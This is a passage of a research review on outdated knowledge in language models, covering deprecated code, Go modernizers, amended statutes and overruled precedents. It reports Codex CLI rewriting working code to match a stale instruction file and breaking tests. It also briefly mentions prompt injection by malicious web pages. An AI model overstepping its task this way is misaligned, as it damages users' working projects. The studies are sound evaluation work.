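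Wu and colleagues also trained small add-on modules for particular library versions, with a router that chose among them. Working conversions rose from 53 to 66, but the number that used deprecated functions also rose, from 18 to 25. These differences are rough because there were only 82 tasks, but they suggest that making code run and keeping it current are partly separate goals, since a deprecated function passes any test that checks only whether the program works.

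### When models write newer code than requested

Results from quantum computing suggest that models don't simply favour older code. Rasyidi and Faiz (2026), in *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions*, asked 17 models to write programs with Qiskit, a quantum-computing library. Each of the 50 tasks had three prompts, one each for versions 0.43 (April 2023), 1.3 (November 2024) and 2.0 (March 2025). They collected three programs per prompt and ran every program on all three versions. The table gives the share of programs that passed on the version the prompt named.

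| Model | Version 0.43 | Version 1.3 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 43% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI | 67% | 25% | 82% |
| Grok 4.20 | 59% | 51% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 | 35% | 4% | 13% |

Llama 3.3, whose training text ends in December 2023, did best on the oldest version, as expected. The three stronger models did best on the newest. When GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, was asked for version 1.3, only 25% of its programs passed on 1.3, but 69% passed on 2.0. Rasyidi and Faiz suggest that it often writes in the newer style even when asked for the older version. They see signs of the same tendency in a few models whose programs for version 0.43 ran almost as well on 2.0.

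The low scores on version 1.3 may have another cause. A program counted as a failure if it triggered a deprecation warning, even if it otherwise ran correctly, and version 1.3 came out in the middle of a large transition. On tasks that involved running or simulating a quantum circuit, fewer than 1% of programs for version 1.3 passed, compared with 32% for version 0.43 and 19% for version 2.0.

Repair success also varied widely with the target version. Rasyidi and Faiz took programs that passed on the Qiskit version they were written for but failed on a newer one, and gave the model the error message and notes on what had changed. GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI fixed every program it tried to update to 2.0, but only 15% of those it tried to update to 1.3. Qiskit 1.3 or a related package might issue warnings that the model couldn't easily avoid, but Rasyidi and Faiz say their tests can't establish why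 version 1.3 is so hard.

Even with that doubt, the scores on version 2.0 don't fit a general preference for old code. It seems more likely that training gives each model a default style for each library, and that a version number doesn't always override it. The default may be old for one library and new for another. If so, time-aware weighting would help projects that have upgraded but could make models less useful to projects that have not. Those projects need a model that can tell versions apart.

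### Old material in the prompt

Coding assistants can also give a model old code. They often search a project for relevant code and add it to the prompt, and an outdated search index may return code from an earlier version of the project. Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, using 17 functions that had recently gained or lost arguments, drawn from five Python projects. They asked two small models to write code that called each function, and varied which definition of it the prompt contained. Nothing in the prompt showed whether a definition was current.

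| Definition in the prompt | Old calls, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Old calls, GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Current only | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Old only | 15 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| None | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Both | 4 of 17 | 5 of 17 |

When given no definition, each model wrote the correct call only once, and neither wrote an old call. Giving them the old definition therefore led them to write old calls in place of assorted other errors. In 22 of the 28 old calls, the model left out an argument added in the current version of the function.

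The models had no information showing that the old definition was out of date, so following it was reasonable. Weng and colleagues therefore describe the result as an upper bound, not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. When both definitions were present, the models made old calls in 24–29% of cases, and the order of the definitions didn't affect the totals. Labelling each piece of retrieved code with its date might reduce the rate further, but the researchers didn't test this.

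Coding agents also read instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, in which developers describe a project and its conventions. These files easily go out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which developers had never modified 73.8% of such files. It also describes how the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library. For 13 days afterwards, an instruction file there still listed version 18 and included an instruction to skip the patterns for version 19.

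Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code followed another. In one, the file specified `print` for messages, but every module used `logging`. Across the projects, each convention appeared sometimes in the file and sometimes in the code, so a model's own preference could not explain the overall result. They then asked Anthropic's Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (with GPT-6 Sol) to add a feature to each project.

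The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex CLI changed working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and 17 of those runs broke tests that had passed before.

Xu and Wu argue that the outdated instruction file takes priority over the project's code because the agent's software presents the file as an instruction, while the model sees the code only as the contents of files it has opened. Developers train models to give instructions priority over text they read while working, so that a malicious web page can't take control of an agent. Old training data is probably not the cause here.

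Their remedy is to add one sentence to the user's own instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. The sentence instructs the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when the documentation and the code disagree, and to report each inconsistency. With this sentence, the agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices. Codex CLI stopped rewriting existing code, and the share of runs that passed all tests rose from 89.4% to 100%.

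The sentence changes which source an agent follows, but doesn't help it work out which is newer. In this experiment, the researchers treated the file as the outdated source in every project. A team replacing a deprecated function might instead write the new rule first and convert the code gradually. Agents following the same sentence would then keep using the deprecated function. The instruction to report inconsistencies is useful in both situations, because a developer can then decide whether to correct the file or the code. Both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs that included this instruction.

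## Old Go idioms and the effort to rewrite the public code

Go is a programming language developed at Google. Its maintainers promise that programs written for version 1.0 will still compile and run on every later version, so when a release offers a better idiom (a customary way to write a common step, such as a loop), the old one keeps working. Calling a deprecated function usually triggers a warning, but most outdated Go code does not. Tests still pass too, so a coding assistant that writes in the old style gets no error to correct.

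In *Using go fix to modernize Go code*, Donovan (2026), a member of the Go team, reports that in December 2024 the team noticed that coding assistants tended to write Go in the style of the mass of older code they had trained on. The assistants often did this even when users asked for the latest idioms, and sometimes denied that a new feature existed when a user named it.

These problems probably have more than one cause. Donovan's sample request asks for the idioms of Go 1.25, which came out in August 2025, so a model trained earlier could not have known the newest of them. But the article's main examples of neglected idioms come from versions 1.18 to 1.22, all public by February 2024. For those, the more likely cause is that old code outnumbers new code. JetBrains' *Write Modern Go Code With Junie and Claude Code* gives the same two explanations and states that all coding agents, including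 the company's own, tend to write obsolete Go. Neither source reports how often this happens.

### Rewriting a loop

The Go team is trying to change the old demonstrations themselves, which weighting, date conditioning and retrieval all leave as they are. Donovan argues that future models will learn current idioms only if the world's open-source Go code contains them. The team therefore built dozens of small programs called modernizers, each of which replaces one old pattern with its modern equivalent. Since Go 1.26, released in February 2026, programmers can run most of them on a whole project with `go fix`.

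Better training data was only one aim of the effort. In the original feature request, *x/tools/gopls/internal/analysis* (adonovan, 2024), Donovan argues that new features make code more concise and doesn't mention AI.

One modernizer updates loops that repeat something n times:

```go
// Before
for i := 0; i < n; i++ {
    f()
}

// After
for range n {
    f()
}
```

Both versions call `f` n times. The modernizer looks for loops of the older form and checks that nothing inside the loop changes the counter `i` or the limit `n`. The newer loop reads its limit only once, at the start, whereas the older one reads it before every pass (Go documentation, 2024). If a loop works through a list of tasks and some tasks add more to the list, the older loop would reach the added tasks but the newer one would stop before them, so the modernizer leaves such loops unchanged.

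It also checks which version of Go the project declares, because versions before 1.22 can't compile the newer loop. *Modernizers & go fix*, a programmer's guide to the command, demonstrates this check on a short program. `go fix` made five kinds of change when the program declared version 1.26, but only two when it declared 1.21. The command thus reliably matches code to a project's version, which the models in the previous section often failed to do.

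The check also slows the spread of new idioms. According to the Go 1.26 release notes, a new project declares the previous Go version by default, so it won't get the newest rewrites until its owner raises the declared version.

### Rewrites that changed the result

Programmers may accept hundreds of these edits after a quick look, so each one has to preserve the program's behaviour. Donovan describes a modernizer that could change it. The team built it to replace `append([]string{}, s...)`, a common way to copy a slice (Go's resizable list), with the clearer `slices.Clone(s)`. But if the slice is empty, the clone can be nil, Go's value for a missing slice, where the old code produced an empty one. A program that saves its data as JSON might then write `null` instead of `[]`. The team left this modernizer out of `go fix`.

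An early version of another modernizer had a more obvious bug. It replaces if-statements that pick the larger or smaller of two numbers, and a user reported this suggestion:

```go
// Before
if x <= 0 {
    y = 30
} else {
    y = x
}

// After
y = max(x, 0)
```

When x is 0, the original sets y to 30 and the rewrite sets it to 0.

A rewrite that preserves behaviour may not be an improvement. In Go 1.26, `go fix` included a modernizer that replaced one way of formatting text with another that used less memory. Six months later the team removed it "due to stylistic concerns", according to *Go 1.27 Release Notes* (2026). Projects that ran `go fix` in between may still contain the rewritten code, and future models may learn its style.

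Language models can attempt broader changes than fixed rules, but they are more likely to break code. *When Modernization Breaks Working Code* (2026) had five models update 100 files from an old version of the web publishing program WordPress to a recent version of the language PHP. Of the original files, 83 were already compatible with the new version. After the models' edits, at most 59 were, and most of the losses were in files that had needed no change.

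Models can also leave a simple job unfinished. *CodeTaste* (2026) had coding agents replace `interface{}` with its newer name, `any`, throughout a Go project. This replacement is also one of the Go team's own rewrites. In the runs it describes, agents completed between 63.3% and 100% of the job. The least complete run missed files generated by another program, which `go fix` also skips.

### Guidelines for coding agents

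JetBrains offers free guidelines that address the problem while an agent is writing code. The company has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells programming tools, including the Go editor GoLand and the coding agent Junie, but the guidelines also work with other companies' agents.

According to JetBrains' *Help AI Coding Agents Write Up-To-Date Code With Modern Golang Skills*, the current version has the agent run a command before editing a file. The command reads the project's Go version and lists short guidelines for that version and earlier ones. If the agent needs more detail, it can run another command for an explanation with code from before and after the change. An agent working on a Go 1.25 project would learn about a function added in 1.25 but not one added in 1.26.

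JetBrains says the guidelines help agents write modern code more reliably but gives no measurements. Its earlier article shows one example, in which an agent replaces a hand-written search loop with the library function `slices.Contains`.

The guidelines should help, since the models Ashik and colleagues tested nearly always replaced deprecated functions when given documentation. The guidelines also name particular features and show how to use them, whereas the requests that failed in Donovan's account were mostly general. Still, an agent may not consult them. *Maybe Don't Rely on Google's "Modern Web Guidance"* quotes an adviser to a similar Google project for web code, who warns there is "no guarantee any guideline will be used for any given prompt".

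Guidelines can cover a feature on the day it comes out, long before any model has trained on it. They don't update existing code, so JetBrains describes them as a complement to `go fix`.

### How much code would have to change

Rewriting old examples has an advantage over giving them less weight, because the model keeps everything else they contain. If an old idiom has a share s of the examples and programmers rewrite a fraction f of those, its share falls to

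s · (1 − f)

An idiom with a 70% share loses its majority once programmers have rewritten about 29% of its uses. For an idiom that starts at 90%, the threshold is about 44%. At the 22% upgrade rate that Wang and colleagues cite for library calls, a 70% share would fall only to about 55%.

A single command should get more people to update than that, and developers seem to want it. *Results from the 2025 Go Developer Survey* (Kulesza, 2026), which had 5,379 respondents, reports that developers asked for help applying best practices. But nobody will run `go fix` on an abandoned project, and the command can't update the old idioms in books, tutorials and forum answers.

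A company that trains models could run the modernizers on its own copy of the public code before training, without waiting for the code's owners to do it. Donovan mentions that the Go team already runs experimental analyses over a large store of public Go packages, so the tools can work at that scale.

This would also make the effect on models fairly easy to measure. Someone could train one small model on the original code and another on the rewritten code, then count how often each uses the old idioms. Nobody appears to have published such a test, or any other measurement of the modernizers' effect on later models. In *Why Go is an Ideal Language for AI-Assisted Software Engineering* (Balahan and Seroter, 2026), two Google employees write that uniform code gives models cleaner training data and that modernizers update the whole Go ecosystem, but they give no figures. Comparing models from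 before and after February 2026 wouldn't isolate the modernizers' effect, because newer models differ in many other ways.

The approach also needs a mechanical rule for what counts as better. The Go team writes such rules for the language and its standard library. For other libraries, *//go:fix inline and the source-level inliner* (Donovan, 2026) introduces a way for library authors to publish their own simple rewrites. *Modernizers & go fix* illustrates the limits of these rewrites with a new function that needs one more argument than the old one. The rewrite can only fill in a fixed value, even if the right value is available one line above.

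Some other languages have similar tools. *Which programming languages offer built-in tools for modernizing your code?* (2026) reports that Dart, another Google language, has its own command, while Java relies on tools from third parties. The approach is harder to apply outside software. A hospital could not replace an old drug with a new one in its past records, because the later test results in each record came from a patient who took the old drug.

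### Old style with a new date

Coding agents keep adding to old code while programmers update it. Amplifying's *Go Coding Agents*, an online tracker, counts 397,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in public Go projects in October 2026 that carried a coding agent's mark. That was 24.2% of the total, and the true share is probably higher because some agents leave no mark.

When an agent writes an old idiom in 2026, the code is dated 2026. Time-aware weighting would then count it among the most valuable examples, and date conditioning would teach a model that people write this way in 2026.

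Whether old idioms would persist depends on how much new code agents write and how they choose. Suppose people use an old idiom 20% of the time, agents use it a fraction m of the time, and agents write a share a of all new code. The old idiom's share of new code is then

(1 − a) · 0.2 + a · m

Suppose also that each new model trains only on the latest code, and that all agents run on the latest model. If agents write a quarter of new code, sample idioms in proportion to their training data, and initially use the old idiom 70% of the time, its share of new code is 32.5% in the first round and about 23% in the next. The share keeps falling towards 20%, the rate at which people use the old idiom, so training on agents' code delays the change but doesn't prevent it.

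Agents that always choose the most likely idiom could prevent the switch to the new one. They start by using the old idiom every time, so m is 1. If they write a quarter of new code, the old idiom's share is 40%, and the next model switches to the new idiom. If they write more than 37.5%, the old idiom keeps its majority and every later model repeats it. The threshold would be lower if people copied the agents' style.

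Evidence that this is happening is indirect. Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, compared Go projects created in September 2025. In projects whose change descriptions mentioned AI tools, on average 93.8% of function names used camelCase, which mixes capitals and small letters, compared with 88.6% in other projects. CamelCase is already the usual style in Go, so this is consistent with assistants reinforcing whatever is common. But the two groups may differ in other ways, and a naming style is not an idiom that newer features have replaced.

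Ordinary quality checks wouldn't break the loop. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, retrained four small code models on their own output for five rounds. Every model ended below its starting score, even when the researchers kept only programs that compiled. They describe the effect of such a filter with the formula

q(c) = p(c) · r(c) / Σ p(c′) · r(c′)

Here p(c) is the probability that the model writes program c, r(c) is the probability that the filter accepts it, and q(c) is the program's share of the accepted code. Old and new Go idioms compile equally well and pass the same tests, so the filter accepts both at the same rate and leaves their proportions unchanged. Song and colleagues didn't study outdated idioms. Their models also received no fresh human code, so the decline they measured is probably steeper than it would be in practice.

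A modernizer can distinguish old Go idioms from new ones. `go fix -diff` lists the changes it would make and signals an error if there are any. A project can run this check on every proposed change, so that an agent has to update its old idioms before its code is merged into the public codebase. A company preparing training data could use the same check to sort recent files by style instead of date.

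## Amended statutes and overruled precedents

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) compared 156,650 decisions by four Thai courts with the statutes current on 1 September 2026. In 50.7% of the decisions, the court had cited at least one section that lawmakers later amended or repealed.

The share of decisions citing a section that has since changed was highest for the Supreme Court, at 67.1%, partly because its decisions go back to 1935. It was 23.3% for a specialised appeal court whose decisions start in 2016. Even among cases from the 2010s, half cited a section that lawmakers rewrote within five years. These figures make the law look less stable than it is, because a decision counts even if only one of the sections it cites has changed. Of the cases later used as test questions, 71% cite some changed law, but about two-thirds of the individual citations still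 match the current text.

### Current law and the law in force

Unlike a replaced medical guideline, a replaced statute usually still governs events that happened while it was in force. New laws generally don't apply to earlier events, although lawmakers can make exceptions. A lawsuit over a 2016 loan guarantee may depend on the law of 2016 even if the court hears it in 2023.

One of the Thai cases shows the difference. An insured woman died without a spouse, children or living parents, and she had not named anyone to receive her old-age payment from the Social Security Fund. Her sister claimed it, but the Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the Social Security Act did not include siblings among the relatives who could receive the money. An amendment added them in 2015. A model that applies the current Act will therefore decide this case wrongly by awarding the sister the payment,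 although that would be the correct result for a death today.

Time-aware weighting therefore suits law poorly, for the same reason that it can work badly for software projects that use old library versions. A model trained with less weight on old statutes and judgments would get more questions about the past wrong, and courts often deal with such questions.

### What the wrong version costs

Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured how much worse models do when they read the wrong version of a statute. They built 1,670 test cases from three courts' decisions, each with the facts, one or more questions and the date of the decision. They gave 13 open-weight models the statutory sections the court had relied on, once as they stood on the date of the decision and once as they stand now.

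Three other language models graded the answers on the 0-to-10 scale that Thai bar examiners use. Scores depend on both the verdict and the reasoning, and an answer with the wrong verdict can score at most 4.

| Change to the cited law since the decision | Cases | Points lost by reading the current text | Right verdict, current text | Right verdict, law in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 487 | 0.01 | 60.9% | 61.2% |
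| Amended | 759 | 0.25 | 57.6% | 59.2% |
| Repealed | 424 | 0.79 | 53.9% | 58.4% |

The larger loss, on repealed law, shows the effect of having no text to read, since the current statute book omits repealed law. On amended law the models did have a text, but it was a version that didn't apply, so only the smaller loss shows the effect of misleading law.

The loss on amended law came entirely from the 428 of 759 cases in which the amendment changed the rule at issue. In those cases, reading the current text lowered the score by 0.45 points. In the other 331, the amendment changed only the wording. For example, the Civil and Commercial Code used to divide marital property equally between the man and the woman on divorce, and now divides it equally between the spouses. Who gets which plot of land is the same under either text.

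The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it matters. The researchers measured size by breaking each text into overlapping sequences of three characters:

d(a,b) = 1 − |T(a) ∩ T(b)| / |T(a) ∪ T(b)|

Here T(a) is the set of sequences in the old text and T(b) the set in the new one, so d is 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts with nothing in common. Rewordings barely lowered the score, however large they were. Changes of rule lowered it by 0.21 points even when the edit was smaller than the median, and by 0.54 when it was larger. In one bankruptcy case, an amendment replaced a reference to "the two preceding sections" with a reference to just one of them, which removed the protection a buyer would have relied on.

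Giving the models the right version of an amended law mainly improved their reasoning. They reached the court's verdict only 1.6 percentage points more often, so a user who wanted a yes or no would seldom have noticed the difference, but a lawyer who relied on the explanation might have. A test that checks only section numbers would also miss most of the improvement, because the models cited nearly the same sections either way.

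The strongest of the 13 models lost the most, up to 0.45 points on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that the penalty grows as models improve, because better models base their answers more closely on the text they are given. That may not hold for the best models of late 2026, which the researchers tested only with the law in force. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 from memory alone, while none of the 13 scored above 5.8 even when given the right sections. A model that knows Thai law that well might notice that a section is too new for the case.

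### Searching by date

A search tool can supply the right version of a statute if it filters by date. Akarajaradwong and colleagues let the same 13 models search either the current statutes or those in force on the date of the decision. The software set the date for the models. The date-filtered search raised scores by 0.11 points on amended law and 0.47 on repealed law.

Those gains are smaller than the losses in the table because the models often didn't find the law. The sections the court had used came up 48% of the time in searches of the dated collection, compared with 40% for the current collection. Several models rarely or never searched and gained nothing. Muse Glimmer, which made about 16 searches per case, gained 0.32 and 1.51 points.

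The right date for the filter is also not obvious. The Thai test uses the date of the decision, but the applicable law usually depends on when the events happened. In a few of the test's cases, the court applied a law that lawmakers had repealed before the judgment, because the events took place before the repeal. A search limited to laws in force on the day of the judgment would miss that law.

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, used the date in the facts instead. They drafted 697 questions about German statutes with a language model, and legal experts kept 312. In one question, a police officer orders a blood test for a drunk-driving suspect in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful because the law that lets police skip the judge in such cases took effect that August.

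The table covers the 113 questions of this kind that involve a single section. It gives the share of answers that earned full marks for applying the right version of the law.

| Model | From memory | Web search | Statutes filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 45.1% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.0% | 62.8% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 12.4% | 15.0% | 46.9% |

The scores from memory are probably too low because the models had instructions to answer only from the legal texts provided and to decline if these were insufficient, but in this condition they received no texts. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 25 of the 113 questions.

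These gains look much larger than the Thai ones, but the baselines differ. Prior and colleagues compare a date-filtered search with no search, while the Thai researchers compare it with a search of current law. The filter itself seems to matter, since accuracy fell substantially when Prior and colleagues removed it from their system on a subset of questions.

Web search helped less with older facts. Models that searched the web scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, on facts dating from after October 2014 than on older ones. Web pages mostly describe current law, which would explain the gap. Without web search, the gap was not significant, and Prior and colleagues call their evidence for a general bias towards recent law mixed.

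Dated statutes also reduce the opposite error, in which a model applies an old rule because the new one came after its training cutoff. In another question, a German tenant emails an objection to an eviction in February 2025. The law had required a signed letter until the start of that year, when an email became enough. On 115 questions like this, ChatGPT-5.1 applied the right version 13.9% of the time from memory and 73.0% with dated statutes.

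### New law applied to old facts

The largest test of whether models apply the wrong version of a law found that they tend to apply new statutes to old disputes. If old text dominated what models learn about law, one would expect the opposite. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, shortly after China's Civil Code replaced a set of older statutes in January 2021. Courts had applied the Code in half of the judgments and the older law in the other half.

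Nine models read the facts and the plaintiff's claims from samples of these cases, then chose the provisions that applied and the version of each. The score for a case is

score = (provisions chosen in the right version) / (provisions chosen by the model, the court or both)

With reasoning switched on, all nine models scored above 0.70 when the Code applied and below 0.25 when the older law did. Between 69% and 94% of each model's errors came from citing the Code where the older law governed, and at most 14% came from the reverse mistake.

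This looks like the third failure described in the first section, in which a model has the knowledge but doesn't use it. When shown a provision on its own, the models correctly identified whether it came from the Code or the older statute 88–100% of the time. They also correctly answered more than 80% of the questions about when the Code applies to earlier events, although there were only 16 of these.

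A short reminder recovered some of that knowledge. When the prompt included an instruction to consider when events happened and whether the new law applied to them retroactively, GPT-5.4's score on old-law cases rose from 0.24 to 0.42 at its highest reasoning setting. The reasoning version of Qwen3-80B went from 0.03 to 0.39. Claude Opus 4.6 improved too, but only to between 0.10 and 0.13. Huang and colleagues measured the effect only on old-law cases, so their results don't rule out that the reminder also leads models to apply repealed law to some new disputes.

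The errors may also matter less than the scores suggest. The Civil Code kept much of the content of the older statutes, so a model that cites the Code in place of an identical older provision is marked wrong but reaches the same result. In Thailand, 44% of the cases with amended law involved only a change of wording, so using the wrong version in those cases did no harm. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the wrong version would have changed the outcome of a Chinese case.

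Language models often fail to identify which version of a statute was in force on a given date. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Chinese statutes, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, was right 60.6% of the time. The same model was right 92.9% of the time when asked whether a particular version was in force, though guessing would get about half of those questions right. A legal assistant might therefore do better by listing candidate versions and checking each one than by trying to recall the right version directly.

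### A change to Indian contract law

A small study from India reports the pattern that the Chinese study didn't find. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) asked three assistants 60 questions about contract law in early 2026. Fifty concerned settled doctrine, such as whether silence counts as accepting an offer. The other ten concerned specific performance, a court order that makes someone do what they promised instead of paying damages. Indian judges had wide discretion over whether to grant it until a 2018 Act made it the normal remedy, subject to exceptions.

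| Assistant | Settled doctrine (50 questions) | Specific performance (10 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 92% | 70% |
| Perplexity | 80% | 60% |
| Meta AI | 72% | 50% |

John and colleagues suggest that the models' training data included the 2018 Act but that the many older judgments outweighed it. They call this "precedent overfitting". The mixture formula also predicts this, since courts had decades to write about the old rule and only a few years for the new one.

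The evidence for this explanation is weak. With ten questions, each answer moves a score by ten percentage points. If ChatGPT's seven errors had been spread at random across the 60 questions, three or more would have been among these ten about 8% of the time. Each of the three assistants also answered only one more question correctly on damages, a topic the study counts as settled, than on specific performance.

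Some of the ten questions don't test the change in the law. The paper describes one as a control question, and another rests on a 1954 Supreme Court judgment. Not all the errors came from outdated law. The 2018 Act introduced a rule that a buyer must give the seller at least 30 days' written notice before hiring someone else to complete a broken contract. Perplexity gave a notice period of seven days, which no version of the law contains.

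One error by Meta AI is closer to what John and colleagues have in mind. In 2022 India's Supreme Court held that the 2018 Act didn't apply to earlier contracts, but in 2024 it recalled that judgment, which left the question open. Meta AI's answer treated the matter as settled and gave a confidence rating of 10 out of 10. But the prompt had asked for a definitive verdict, which may have made the answer less likely to mention that the law was uncertain.

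The researchers also used the assistants as ordinary customers do, without access to the training data. Perplexity searches the web before it answers, so an outdated answer could come from a page it found rather than from what the model had learned. John and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish the cause. Asking the same questions without web search would help, as would counting separately the wrong answers that match the old rule.

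The assistants' confidence ratings did not help identify the errors. The ratings were 9 or 10 for all 19 of Meta AI's wrong answers, for 9 of Perplexity's 14, and for 4 of ChatGPT's 7.

If the Indian result is real, it might differ from the Chinese one because the two countries changed their laws differently. China replaced whole statutes with a code that has a new name and new article numbers, so the citations in almost any text about the old law show which law it is about. India rewrote sections of an existing Act. A 2005 judgment and a 2025 judgment can both cite section 10 of the Specific Relief Act but refer to different rules, so a model has fewer clues for telling the eras apart. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but a study could ask the same models about both kinds of change.

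### Reading that a case was overruled

In countries such as the United States and India, much of the law comes from earlier court decisions, or precedents, which later courts must usually follow. A court overrules a precedent when it declares that the earlier decision no longer binds. The old opinion stays in the law reports unchanged, and only the later opinion shows that it has lost its force.

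Early tests of overruling demanded very little of models. In LegalBench, a 2023 collection of legal tasks, a model reads one sentence from an opinion and must say whether it overrules an earlier case. The wording often gives the answer away, so a model can do well without knowing which precedents are still good law.

*Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) used whole opinions instead, drawn from 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which a majority explicitly overruled an earlier decision. Each model received the later opinion, typically about 17,600 words, and was given three tasks. The first was to name every case the opinion overruled. The second was to say whether it overruled a particular case, where the answer was always yes. The third was to say whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, which is impossible.

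| Model | Name the overruled cases | Confirm the overruling | Reject the reversed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shallow rules, such as the rule that an earlier case can't overrule a later one, rather than on legal reasoning. The perfect scores on the reversed claim do require only comparing two dates. But the second task may understate what the models had read. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right cases 73% of the time but confirmed an overruling only 42% of the time, although confirming should be easier. It answered "unknown", which the prompt allowed, in 131 of the 236 cases. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times, but it denied an overruling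 in 55 cases where the opinion it was given announced one.

The paper describes three kinds of error in the first task. Some answers were incomplete, such as one that gave only one of the two precedents overruled by *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991). In other answers, models named a case that the opinion merely mentioned, or one that appears nowhere in the text. One model answered that a 1914 decision had overruled a case from 1925, which had not yet been decided.

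Accuracy also depended on when the Court had written the opinion:

| Model | 1810–1881 (17 pairs) | 1882–1953 (65 pairs) | 1954–2025 (154 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.3% | 53.8% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 72.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.6% | 24.6% | 39.0% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to archaic language, older citation styles and mostly modern training text. That may be right for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's decline is small enough to be chance, given only 17 pairs in the oldest group, so old opinions aren't necessarily too hard for a model. The modern overrulings are also more famous, and a model may have memorized some of them. Asking the same questions without the opinion would show which ones a model can answer from memory.

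The prompt contained the overruling opinion, so the study tests whether a model can find the overruling in a long document. It doesn't show that models prefer overruled law. A lawyer more often starts with the old case and needs to know whether anything later has overruled it. The study also used models from 2025, and newer ones probably read long opinions better.

### An overruled standard in a commercial tool

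Legal research tools that search a publisher's databases before a language model writes the answer can still present an overruled standard as current law. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, whose answer about abortion law applied the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. Under that test, courts struck down laws that put a substantial obstacle in the way of an abortion before the fetus could survive outside the womb. The US Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Courts now apply a much weaker test, under which a law stands if it has a rational basis.

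The example shows that the error can happen but not how often. Magesh and colleagues ran this query as a trial before building their test set and left it out of their results. In the main test of more than 200 queries, the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or wrongly sourced answers 17% to 33% of the time. That range combines every kind of error, including invented rules and misdescribed cases, so it doesn't show how often the tools relied on overruled law.

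Magesh and colleagues' explanation of why legal search is difficult fits the *Casey* answer well. Most search systems look for text that resembles the question, and an overruled opinion can resemble it as closely as a valid one. *Casey* discusses at length how to judge abortion laws, and opinions from the next 30 years quote its test. Even if the search finds the newer case, the researchers warn, a model may still apply a rule that appeared far more often in its training data.

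The date filter that helped with Thai and German statutes would not be enough to catch overruled cases. A database can store start and end dates for each version of a statute, but an opinion has only the date the court issued it. The tool also needs a record of which later cases overruled the opinion and on which points, since a court can overrule one part of a decision without overruling the rest. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters already sell services that flag overruled cases for lawyers, so the information needed to catch the *Casey* error existed.

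Overruled precedents also remain in use less than repealed statutes do. US courts usually apply a new ruling to every case that is still open, even if the events in the case happened before the ruling. A tool that answers questions about pending US cases could therefore reasonably put the latest ruling first, but putting the latest statute first would have given the Thai woman's sister the wrong answer.

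## Which year a language model takes as the present

People who ask a factual question rarely name a date, because they want the answer as of today. A model trained on text from many years then has to give one year's answer without being told which year. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, measured which year models' answers match. Meta's Llama 2, whose training text runs to September 2022, mostly answered as if the year were about 2019.

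### Twenty thousand questions without dates

Zhao and colleagues started from Wikipedia tables with entries for every year from 2010 to 2023. GPT-4 wrote questions from the tables, and the researchers kept 20,148 that had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. The questions did not mention a year. The researchers checked 200 by hand and found that 92.5% were sound.

They compared each of the model's answers with the correct answer for every year from 2000 to 2023, using an F1 score, which measures how much the wording overlaps. They then averaged the scores across questions for each year. The year with the highest average shows which period the model mostly answers from.

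A peak in 2019 could mean that the model never learned many of the newer answers, or that it learned them but gave older ones. To find out which, the researchers fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 on 5,000 questions paired with their 2022 answers. They chose questions that the model could already sometimes answer correctly, so that training would teach it which year's answers to give, not new facts. They then tested it on questions from other Wikipedia pages.

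| Version of Llama 2 70B | F1, 2022 answers | F1, best-matching year |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompted with the year and examples | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned on 2022 answers | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Fine-tuned on the latest answer it knew | 25.7 | 57.9 |

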